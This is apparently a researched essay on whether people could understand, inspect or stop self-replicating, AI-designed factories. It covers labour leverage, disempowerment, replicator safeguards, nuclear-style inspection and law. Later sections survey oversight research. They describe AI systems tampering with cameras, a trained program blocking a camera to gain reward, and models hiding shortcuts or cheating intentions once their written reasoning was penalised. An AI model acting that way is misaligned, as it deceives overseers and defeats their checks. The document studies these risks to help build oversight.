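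Employers can also pay people to keep working. *SK hynix labor, management reach tentative agreement for 2026 wages* (Nam, 2026) reports that a tentative deal in August 2026 would give about 35,000 employees of the chip maker SK Hynix roughly 700 million won each. The deal made a general strike less likely. Three-fifths of the money would come as company shares, so employees who later stopped production could lower the value of their own shares. At Hyundai, the union's longest walkout in a decade also ended in a tentative wage deal, as *Hyundai Motor's union reaches preliminary wage deal, averting more strikes* (AsiaOne, 2026) reports.

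Large payments can divide workers too. *Samsung's biggest union loses majority status after bonus talks* (Fan, 2026) reports that the union's membership fell sharply after it negotiated bonuses, and that it lost its status as the majority union as a result.

These disputes show that workers in important industries have real bargaining power, but they give little evidence of whether workers would use it to stop a dangerous project. The Straits Times' *Samsung’s $516,400 bonus fuels labour disputes across South Korea* (2026) reports that some unions are demanding protection for jobs threatened by AI as well as more money. But workers who strike to keep their jobs may have no objection to what their factory makes.

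A worker who refuses to do the work alone gives up a wage and probably changes nothing. The very high pay in the *AI 2027* zones would make refusing even harder, and workers might believe that a rival country would build the factories anyway. If they were right, their refusal would change who owned the first robot army but wouldn't stop it from being built.

### Specialists and replaceable workers

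Refusing to work is more effective when employers cannot find replacements. Suppose the 1,000 technicians in the earlier example each took three years to train. If 300 left, the plant might be idle for years, whatever wages the owner offered to newcomers. Suppose instead that 10,000 people work on a building site where an AI system tells each of them what to do. Newcomers can start after a morning's instruction, so if 3,000 people walk out and 3,000 others want the jobs, the site loses about a day. To stop it for longer, the strikers would also have to persuade everyone who might replace them to refuse the work.

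Labour process theory, a tradition in the study of work, helps explain the difference. *Labor, Capital, and Machine* (2026) summarises it as the view that managers try to control workers but also need their initiative and cooperation. Chip technicians could put pressure on their employer without leaving, by doing exactly what the written instructions said and nothing more. Work on the AI-directed site requires only following instructions exactly, so the same tactic would have little effect there.

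A strike by specialists can sometimes slow rival countries at the same time. If two rivals depended on advanced chips from Taiwan, a strike by Taiwanese technicians would slow both, but a strike by builders in only one of them would leave the other free to continue.

The specialists' advantage may not last. There are so few of them that an employer could afford to pay each one a great deal. A $400,000 bonus for each of the 1,000 technicians would cost $400 million, while an advanced chip plant can cost tens of billions. The technicians would also lose their advantage once AI systems had learned their unwritten knowledge, for example from the head cameras described earlier. Replaceable workers can still stop a project if they organise well and control something that is hard to get elsewhere, as the concrete strike showed. But in general, a refusal by the chip technicians is more effective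 while nobody else can do their work.

### Power over people who are still needed

Cotra considers it plausible that AI systems could take over the world and keep firm control while people still did important physical jobs. But she adds that AI systems would have to become self-sufficient before killing everyone, or they would destroy themselves too.

The two points are compatible, since slave owners depended on the people they enslaved and still ruled them. Needing people's labour gives a ruler a reason to keep them alive, but not to let them decide anything. It also doesn't protect people whose labour isn't needed. If AI systems needed ten million workers, killing the rest of humanity would not by itself shut the systems down, provided those ten million could still live and work.

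A strike would still be a serious threat. If everyone the AI systems depended on stopped work for long enough, the machines would break down or run out of power. But hospitals and homes might lose power at the same time, and the strikers would have to hold out longer than the machines. As the number of necessary workers fell, fewer people would have to agree to a strike, but an AI system would also have fewer people to bribe, threaten or replace.

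Cotra adds that AI systems could become self-sufficient partly by manipulating or coercing people into building what they need, perhaps in secret. In that case the workers would be protected only until they finished the job. She concludes that people should adopt measures to control AI before it is obviously self-sufficient.

### Taxes, soldiers and strikes

The same question arises even if no AI system tries to take over. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that companies and governments have served people partly because they depended on them. A company needs workers, who can demand better pay or go on strike. A government needs taxpayers and soldiers, so it has a reason to keep its citizens healthy, educated and reasonably content.

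If AI did the work, companies could ignore strikes. Governments could collect their revenue from automated industries and use machines as soldiers and police. Each step could look sensible on its own because AI would be cheaper or better than people. Citizens could still vote, but Kulveit and colleagues argue that votes and consumer choices would also have less influence as AI took over more of the economy, culture and government. As people became less important to the economy, they would have less political power to protect their incomes.

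Part of their historical evidence comes from the sociologist Charles Tilly, who argued that European rulers had to bargain with their subjects for the money and men they needed to fight wars, and that these bargains helped create representative government. Kulveit and colleagues also point to rentier states, which get much of their revenue from a resource such as oil instead of from taxing their citizens' work, and so have less reason to respond to what those citizens want.

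Norway is an obvious exception, because it earns a great deal from oil and remains a democracy. But it was a democracy before it found the oil, so it may show that institutions can outlast the conditions that created them, but not that they would survive if the state no longer needed its citizens for anything. Slavery does not fit a simple version of the argument, since slave owners needed labour and did not serve the people who supplied it. It suggests that being needed helps people only if they can withhold their work without suffering too much for it, which is the fourth premise of the argument about refusal.

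The Oxford economist Jean-Paul Carvalho makes a similar argument in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (2025). He says that advanced economies built welfare states to stave off the threat of socialist revolution. Capable AI and humanoid robots would end the mutual dependence between workers and the owners of capital, so elites would have an incentive to undo reforms such as public education and no incentive to support a universal basic income. Leading AI companies could also cut off a country's access to critical AI applications, which would be the equivalent of a national strike. Carvalho calls this scenario a tail risk, meaning an unlikely but extreme outcome.

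### Would everyone lose power, or only most people?

Tom Davidson, who co-wrote *The Industrial Explosion*, disputes part of this in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*. He agrees that people would stop earning wages, but argues that the income would go to the owners of capital, who are human. If AI systems did earn money of their own, governments could tax it at more than 50 per cent. So he expects power to end up with a small group of people unless the AI systems are misaligned. He guesses that everyone losing power even though alignment has been solved is about a tenth as likely as either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

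Davidson also raises the objection that critics made to Christiano's story: a few dozen leaders with truthful AI advisers could agree to keep control. He thinks that because the process is gradual, people could learn about it and respond as it happened.

Kulveit replied that owning shares or receiving tax money helps people only while the state enforces their rights, so both proposals would make people depend more on the state. He also doubted that formal ownership always brings real control. Britain's tax authority, for instance, still collects revenue in the King's name, but the King has very little say in how much it collects or how the government spends it. One reader objected that British kings lost their power through violence, since Parliament's supporters fought a civil war and executed one of them. Davidson answered that property already depends completely on the state. Another participant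 pointed out that someone who loses their savings today can still earn a wage, but could not if nobody needed their work.

This disagreement matters a great deal to presidents and chief executives but less to workers such as welders, because both Davidson and Kulveit expect most people to lose the power that comes from being able to stop work. A small group of human owners might treat most people better than misaligned machines would, but people could not count on that.

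In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that such scenarios treat people as onlookers. He points to the Luddites, who broke textile machinery in 1811 and 1812, to the farm workers who attacked threshing machines in the Swing Riots of the 1830s, and to recent strikes over AI in creative industries. He adds that AI now threatens highly skilled professionals, who may find it easier to organise than earlier workers did. He expects conflict to redirect the spread of AI, and perhaps reverse it in places.

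These examples support his claim that people would resist, but they don't show that resistance would succeed. Jedlička concedes that the direct effects of the machine-breaking were often short-lived. He also imagines an "AI-loyalist" bloc of people whose livelihoods depend on the AI industry. Workers with large bonuses paid in shares might well join it, and they would be best placed to stop the work.

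### Which loss comes first

People can lose both the ability to understand a factory and the ability to stop it by refusing to work. Which they lose first depends on whether AI takes over design before robots take over the physical work.

| Scenario | People first lose the ability to | What happens to the other ability |
|---|---|---|
| *AI 2027*'s special economic zones | Understand | They can refuse until robots replace them |
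| Altman's first million robots | Refuse | They may still understand until the designs change too much |
| Christiano's story | Refuse, since machines already do most of the physical work | They stop understanding as designs outrun them |
| Critch's production web | Probably understand, as directors give up their meetings | They can refuse until the firms are fully automated |
| Lee's slow automation | Understand, if AI designs the factories | They can refuse for decades, because some jobs still need people |
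| A nanofactory designed by a superintelligence | Understand | They can refuse until the first device can copy itself |
| A nanofactory designed by people | Refuse, once the first device can copy itself | They may still understand while the copies stay the same |

In Christiano's story, people can still legally shut the factories down after machines take over the physical work. But they would have to do it as owners or governments, because no human workers would be left to walk out.

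## How machine-built factories could be checked and stopped

Once a factory has no human workers who could walk out, its owners or a government need another way to stop it, and a way to tell when they should. Some safeguards require very little understanding of the factory. For example, a supplier can stop delivering chips without knowing what the factory makes, but an inspector needs to know much more to judge whether it could make weapons.

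### Machines that carry no plans

Each machine in von Neumann's scheme carries a complete description of itself. Ralph Merkle, who co-wrote *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, designed a "broadcast architecture" in which the machines don't carry these descriptions. One central computer stores the plans and sends instructions to many constructors, which carry them out and store nothing. A passage that Freitas and Merkle quote calls the constructors "gutless wonders", barely able to interpret a command such as to move an arm one nanometre to the left. Drexler had proposed something similar in *Nanosystems*, with pressure waves as the signal. Freitas and Merkle compare the arrangement to a living cell, whose nucleus keeps the DNA and sends messenger molecules to as many as ten million ribosomes, which build proteins.

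Someone can stop such a system by switching off the transmitter. They don't have to understand the constructors or even find them all, because a constructor that receives no signal does nothing. In a method called exponential assembly, tiny robot arms on two facing surfaces build more arms, so their number keeps doubling. Freitas and Merkle explain that these arms depend on outside sources for parts and power as well as control signals, which adds a second limit.

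The idea could also work for large machines. Foresight Institute's *Feynman's path to nanotech part 3* suggests that scientists and engineers on Earth could keep the designs for every space-based self-replicating system and transmit them as needed.

Freitas and Merkle see an advantage in an operator being able to quickly redirect the constructors to build something new. But anyone who took over the transmitter could also change what a billion constructors were making all at once. Freitas and Merkle acknowledge that local control is more robust and adaptable than central control, though they would probably choose central control for safety. A company whose factory stopped whenever the signal was interrupted would be tempted to store the plans on site.

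The central computer's broadcast could also include instructions for building a machine that doesn't need a broadcast. In von Neumann's terms, the constructors are D without I(D), the instructions for building D. A constructor that can build almost anything can probably build a memory containing I(D), so somebody has to check what the central computer sends. If an AI system writes the instructions and no person can read them, people can still switch the system off but may not know when they need to.

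AI systems now prove major theorems and design chips, but nobody has built a factory that copies itself from raw materials. In 2004, Freitas and Merkle expected the opposite order, and AI in replicators hardly seemed a problem. They reasoned that a replicator needs far less memory and computing power than a human-level intelligence, so people would probably build replicators long before AI, and the early ones would carry no AI. They warned that adding one would increase the risk to the public. Leaving AI out of the constructors would not help much if an AI system ran the central computer.

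### Guidelines written for accidents

The broadcast architecture is one of several safeguards in guidelines that came from a February 1999 workshop in Monterey, California. The Foresight Institute and the Institute for Molecular Manufacturing sponsored the workshop, and Drexler and Merkle took part. The guidelines' main rule was that no artificial replicator should be able to copy itself in a natural, uncontrolled environment. Freitas and Merkle, who both helped draft the guidelines, list design features that support this rule. A replicator should depend on an artificial fuel or "vitamin" not found in nature, keep an audit trail of what it has copied, and have a termination date. It should also encrypt its plans so that any copying error turns them into nonsense.

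Encrypting a machine's plans prevents machines from evolving, because a copying error leaves the new machine without usable plans and therefore unable to reproduce. Without encryption, a small error might produce a slightly different machine that still worked, and such errors could add up over many generations.

A termination date limits how many machines can be built. If a single machine and its copies double in number every month, and all of them stop working on the same day a year after the first one starts, there can never be more than 4,096. The limit disappears if a machine can give its copies a later date.

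A designer could deliberately remove either feature. In *Foresight Guidelines for Responsible Nanotechnology Development*, Jacobstein (2006) wrote that engineers could make replicators as safe as they liked by adding layers of such controls, and cited 137 design properties that might each provide a control. But he also thought that a determined and sophisticated group could, with considerable difficulty, build replicators able to spread in the wild. The guidelines are well suited to designers who want to avoid accidents. An AI system with hidden goals, like the one in *AI 2027*, would be closer to Jacobstein's determined group.

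After the US National Institutes of Health issued guidelines in the 1970s for research that combined DNA from different organisms, privately funded laboratories kept submitting their plans for review even though they didn't have to. This made Jacobstein optimistic about voluntary rules. The comparison with machine-built factories is limited, however, because those laboratories had human scientists who could explain their experiments to the reviewers, and the number of experiments did not double every year.

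In *Safe Exponential Manufacturing* (2004), Phoenix and Drexler proposed fixed nanofactories in place of free-living assemblers. They argued that since manufacturers would not need anything like a dangerous self-replicating nanomachine, governments can and should go beyond guidelines and prohibit building one. A nanofactory could still make missiles while obeying every rule about replication. Phoenix and Drexler were more worried about weapons, which they expected to be easier to build than self-replicating nanomachines and more attractive to investors.

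A ban also has to define what it prohibits, and self-replication is a poor criterion. Foresight Institute's *Self-replicating machines and risk* compares two nanofactories that can make the same range of products. One turns acetylene gas into small building blocks and then assembles them. The other is supplied with ready-made blocks and only assembles them. The simpler machine could easily copy itself, since it does perhaps a tenth of the work and could be made of blocks. The machine that starts with gas would need perhaps 100 times as much machinery to copy itself. Yet it would be far more useful to a government that wanted to develop its own nanotechnology, and it can also make the simpler machine.

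The example has the same flaw as the robot that "reproduces" by inserting a fuse. The simpler machine copies itself only because somebody else supplies nearly finished parts. A rule based on closure would treat the two machines more sensibly, because inspectors would have to ask what each needs from outside and who could supply it.

### Parts that people can withhold

If a factory cannot make its own chips, the people who sell them can stop it from multiplying. They need to understand very little about the factory to do this, only where the chips go and that the factory cannot make them or get them elsewhere.

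Cutting off supplies takes time to work if the factories have a stockpile. Suppose 1,000 factories double in number every year and have saved enough chips to build 7,000 more. After the last delivery, they can keep doubling for three years, to 8,000. A supplier who delivers only enough for the next few months keeps much more control, but the factories' owners will probably complain that a single late shipment could stop production.

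Withholding a cheap part that wears out quickly may be more useful for stopping existing factories than withholding an expensive chip. If a chip lasts ten years, withholding it ends growth but leaves the existing factories running. If they need a new filter or grinding wheel every month, they stop soon after their stocks run out. The earlier calculation, in which a fixed supply of imported parts limited growth, covered only the parts needed for new copies.

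Engineers could deliberately design machines to need a particular artificial fuel, as the Foresight guidelines recommend, but a clever designer could probably remove that dependence. Dependence on advanced chips is harder to remove because chips are difficult to make. But it may not last either, because a supplier who threatens to stop deliveries gives the factory's owners a reason to find other suppliers or make the chips themselves.

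People might not notice when a factory stopped needing them. They could check by choosing a part that only they were supposed to supply and withholding it for a month. If the factory kept running after its known stocks had run out, it must have had another source, and people could no longer stop it by withholding the part. If it stopped, the test would be inconclusive, because the factory might really depend on the part or the AI system running it might have shut it down to look dependent.

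### Comparing a plant with its design

Nuclear inspectors have decades of experience checking complicated plants whose owners may have something to hide. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries do not secretly divert nuclear material to weapons. Under its current rules, a country must send the agency preliminary design information as soon as it decides to build a nuclear plant. The country later adds details of the layout, the equipment and how material will move through the plant.

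Inspectors look for gaps in this description and then compare it with the real plant. They visit during construction, when they can still see pipes that concrete will later hide, and return throughout the plant's life to look for changes. They also measure the nuclear material going in and out, and use seals and cameras to monitor it between visits.

Inspectors can do some of the checking without understanding the plant. At a plant built to separate plutonium from used nuclear fuel in Rokkasho, Japan, inspectors have recorded the pipework with a three-dimensional laser scanner. Software compares a new scan with an old one and marks whatever has moved. Inspectors could scan a robot factory in the same way and confirm that it matched its drawings, even if nobody understood how the factory worked.

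Factory inspectors could not tell whether the drawings were safe. Nuclear inspectors know that centrifuges that enrich uranium for power stations can also enrich it for bombs, so they know to take samples and check how the operators have connected the machines. Without a design they could read, factory inspectors would not know what to sample, or which of 500 small changes since the last visit mattered. They would have to investigate every change or guess, and parts that looked useless might matter, as they did in Thompson's evolved circuit.

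Nuclear inspectors also have a scarce material to track. A factory that makes weapons from steel, copper and carbon uses the same materials as one that makes motors. Jacobstein likewise argued that nanotechnology would be harder to control than uranium because it could run on carbon. For robot factories, advanced chips may be the closest equivalent to uranium, since few companies make them and every robot needs some computing.

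### How quickly inspectors would fall behind

Suppose that 100 robot factories exist, and there are just enough inspectors to check each of them once a year. The number of factories then doubles every year while the inspectors' capacity grows by 10 per cent a year. After *n* years, the share of factories they can check is

coverage = (1.1 / 2)^*n* = 0.55^*n*

After four years there are 1,600 factories, and the inspectors can check 146 of them, or about 9 per cent. After eight years there are 25,600, and the inspectors can check 214, or 0.8 per cent.

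Slowing the factories' growth would help more than hiring inspectors faster. If inspectors' capacity grew by 50 per cent a year, coverage would still fall to 1 per cent in about 16 years. With Binder's longer doubling time of 2.2 years, and inspectors' capacity growing at the original 10 per cent, the fall would take about 21 years.

Random inspections are good at finding widespread cheating, even when they cover few factories. If somebody has secretly altered 1 per cent of the 25,600 factories, and inspectors choose 214 at random, they have about an 88 per cent chance of visiting at least one altered factory. If only one factory in the country has been altered, their chance is below 1 per cent, which is a serious weakness when that factory can make copies of itself.

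The calculation assumes that each factory has to be studied from scratch. If most factories were exact copies of a few approved designs, people could study those designs once and use scanners to check that each factory matched. They could also give the whole job to AI inspectors, whose numbers could grow as fast as the number of factories, but people would then have to check whether the inspectors were telling the truth.

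### Getting an AI system to report what it knows

Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu described this problem in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2021), a report for the Alignment Research Center, which Christiano founded. In their example, an AI system controls the locks and mechanical defences of a vault that holds a diamond, because they are too complicated for people to operate. The system has learned to predict what the vault's camera will show after any sequence of actions, and it chooses a sequence that leads to a picture that would satisfy people.

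A thief might take the diamond and put a picture of it in front of the camera. The AI system's internal model may represent the theft, because predicting what the camera will show requires a detailed model of the vault. But the prediction shows a diamond, so people watching the screen approve. They would like to ask the system whether the diamond is still there and get an answer based on all the information in its model.

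People could train a "reporter", an extra part of the system that answers questions about the vault, by rewarding it for correct answers on, say, 10,000 cases where they are sure of the truth. The resulting reporter might translate the system's information about the vault into plain language, or it might predict what a person watching the camera would believe and give that as its answer. Either kind would get all 10,000 cases right. Their answers would differ only when the camera misleads people, so people could not label those cases correctly.

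Christiano, Cotra and Xu tested ideas by having one side propose a training method and the other describe a plausible way it could fail. For example, trainers could favour simpler reporters, hoping that translating is simpler than imitating a person. That fails if the AI system represents the vault in terms so unlike human ones that translating is harder. Trainers could also use better-informed people, perhaps with AI assistants, to answer harder questions. The reporter might then learn to imitate those people, including their mistakes when something fools them.

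In early 2022 the center offered prizes for new ideas. It received 197 proposals and awarded $274,000, but no proposal solved the problem. The test is very strict, because a proposal fails if anyone can think of a consistent story in which it goes wrong. A proposal that fails might therefore still work well on real systems.

Researchers have since tried to read answers from the numbers inside language models. In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022), Burns, Ye and colleagues looked for an internal pattern that, like truth, gives a statement and its negation opposite values. On yes-or-no questions, answers read from this pattern were on average about 4 percentage points more accurate than the answers the models gave when asked outright. But a character's opinions can also be consistent in this way. In *Challenges with Unsupervised LLM Knowledge Discovery*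 (2023), Farquhar, Varma and colleagues showed that such methods may pick out whatever feature is most prominent, including the opinion of someone mentioned in the text.

In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023), Mallen, Brumley and colleagues ran a closer test. They trained models to give systematically wrong answers whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the question, then trained simple detectors on the models' internal activity. The best detector recovered 89 per cent of the difference in performance between truthful and untruthful settings, and 75 per cent on questions harder than those used to train it. That is encouraging, because people would need detectors trained on cases they can check to work on harder cases they can't. But the researchers knew the right answers to the hard questions, and inspectors in a factory they didn't understand would not.

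Christiano later suggested a method that might avoid translation. If a vault's camera has always shown a diamond because a diamond was there, software could look for occasions when the picture seemed normal for a different reason. Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues created four sets of test cases for this in *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (2023). Their techniques beat simple alternatives on most of the sets but were far from perfect. In Christiano's story of factories and corrupted cameras, a warning from such software could prompt people to stop a factory even if they didn't know what was wrong with it. But in an economy that changed every month, the software would probably also raise many false alarms, and people might start ignoring it.

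### Approving steps instead of outcomes

The AI systems in Christiano's story learn to corrupt cameras because their training rewards good final results, however the systems achieve them. Developers could instead reward each step that a person judges to be a good idea at the time. Andreas Stuhlmüller and Jungwon Byun of the research organisation Ought argued for this approach in *Supervise Process, not Outcomes* (2022). An engineer would approve a change to a factory because the reasons for it made sense, and the AI system would get no reward for an accounting trick that made the factory look profitable a year later.

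In one experiment in *MONA* (2025), Farquhar, Varma and colleagues trained a program to push a box into a hole on a simulated grid while a camera watched. The camera was supposed to end the task after one box, but the program could earn more reward by blocking the camera with a box and then pushing in others. With ordinary training, it learned to block the camera. MONA instead rewarded each move according to how good an overseer thought it was, and later rewards did not affect the score for earlier moves. Blocking the camera therefore earned no credit for the boxes pushed in afterward, and the program learned to push in one box as intended.

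This worked without the overseer having to detect the trick, which is the main appeal for anyone worried about unreadable plans. But the overseer had to be able to tell useful moves from useless ones. If a factory design had a strange feature that would save a lot of energy in ten years, and no engineer could see why, the method would give the AI system no reason to propose it, so people would get safer designs but miss some good ones.

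Approval can also fail if people review each step separately. In the divided motor plant described earlier, a supervisor could approve every weld, cable and cabinet without learning what the plant was for. Somebody would have to approve the plan as a whole, and understand it well enough to see what the steps would produce together.

Many current AI systems write out their reasoning before they act, so an overseer could read it to judge a proposed step. But training can make that reasoning less complete, as Google reported in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (October 2026). During one training run, developers penalised the model for taking shortcuts and accidentally applied the penalty to its written reasoning. The number of shortcuts it openly discussed fell by 61 per cent, but the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent.

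Anyone who had judged the model by its reasoning would have thought it was improving. The repairs in Christiano's story have the same effect. Google cites the accident to explain why it does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI had seen something similar in a deliberate experiment, described in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025). When they penalised reasoning that revealed an intention to cheat, the model learned to hide the intention and went on cheating. Written reasoning can still be useful evidence for factory inspectors, but they would need to know how the developers had trained the model. A company under pressure to make its model look safe would have a reason to penalise incriminating reasoning.

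### What the law covers

The European Union has the most relevant law on physical machines. Its Machinery Regulation, 2023/1230, is due to replace an older directive on 20 January 2027. It covers machines with "self-evolving" behaviour, meaning that they can change how they act by learning. Such a machine must stay within its defined task and movement space. Software that makes safety decisions must record data about them, and the maker must ensure that the machine can be corrected at all times. Autonomous mobile machines must also let a supervisor stop them remotely.

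In Europe, makers have to prepare technical documents that explain a machine's drawings and how it works. The rules also apply to companies that build machines for their own use, so a robot factory could not avoid them by keeping all its robots. If someone later changes a machine in a way its maker did not plan, and the change creates a new danger, that person can become subject to the maker's duties.

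A regulator could use these rules to require an explanation of a machine-built robot. But the regulation exists mainly to prevent injuries, and a factory can be safe for the people near it while making something its owners would never have approved. A company could also submit explanations that an AI system wrote and no engineer could follow. The strictest checks, carried out by an outside body, apply to learning systems that perform safety functions, so they might not cover a system that only designed new robots. The regulation also exempts machinery specially designed for military use, the area where governments would be most tempted to build quickly.

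US Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026, but it has not become law. According to their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the bill would ban superintelligent AI and pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency has set rules. The agency would supervise the removal of dangerous abilities, such as subverting a shutdown command, and violators could go to prison for up to 20 years.

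The bill would also ban any AI system with one of six "superintelligence precursor characteristics". According to Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), these include the ability to automate AI research and to hack into computers. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) also lists deceiving people, modifying its own functions, and helping to design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. Self-replication is not among them, and the sponsors' summary does not mention it either.

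The bill could still prevent many machine-built factories by banning the AI systems that would design them. It would do less to stop a factory that copied itself under the control of ordinary software. Reason objects that the bill would also outlaw AI already in use, since its sponsors say today's models can automate research and hack into computers. Casar has since called for a narrower law against AI that builds better AI, which would affect factories even less directly.

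Other American bills do mention self-replication. Senate bill 2938 of 2025, whose text appears on congress.wiki, would have the government report on "self-replication capabilities" among the results of AI tests. The *AI Research and Threat Assessment Act*, from the office of Rep. Sherman, describes proposed research into ways to monitor AI systems for self-replication and prevent it. Both bills seem to address AI systems that copy themselves, and neither sets rules for self-replicating factories.

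Freitas and Merkle recount that in 2003 the U.S. House passed a nanotechnology bill that called for a study of whether self-replicating nanoscale machines needed safety standards. The final law called only for a study of "molecular self-assembly", a process chemists could already carry out.

### The price of designs that people can read

A law could require that qualified people be able to explain a factory before anyone builds it. The loss would depend on how much worse the best explainable design was. If it produced 20 per cent less than the best design of any kind, the owner would lose that 20 per cent every year in an economy that isn't growing.

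In an economy where factories build factories, the output lost by choosing an explainable design compounds. If the best unexplained design doubles in a year when all its output goes into growth, an explainable design that produces 20 per cent less takes 1.25 years, ignoring wear. After ten years the unexplained factories have multiplied by 1,024 and the explainable ones by 256, a quarter as much.

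If only one company or country accepts the rule, it bears this whole burden alone, while everyone else shares the benefit of a lower risk. Jacobstein warned that very strict rules could put the nations that followed them at an economic and military disadvantage, and that people would ignore guidelines they thought too restrictive. If every competitor accepted the rule, none would fall behind, and customers would bear most of the burden by waiting longer for cheaper goods. A delay of a few years might matter little for most goods, but it could matter a great deal to someone who needed a new medicine.

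A rule for a single market can spread the cost more evenly between domestic and foreign companies. For example, foreign companies must meet European machinery rules to sell machines in Europe. But the rules cover only the machines, not the goods that machines make elsewhere. A foreign factory whose workings people can't follow could still undercut an explainable European one by exporting motors instead of robots.

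Governments could make an explanation requirement less burdensome by basing it on what the machines in a factory can make. The winding machines described earlier could remain unexplained, as long as people could easily replace them. Robots and machine tools that could build almost anything would need readable plans, known suppliers and a stop control that the factory's own AI system did not run. Companies would keep many of the gains from strange designs, but they would have to give up some versatility or pay engineers to understand the versatile machines. Inspectors would also need good evidence that machines described as single-purpose could not make other things. If no person could read a machine's design, inspectors might have to get that evidence from another AI system.
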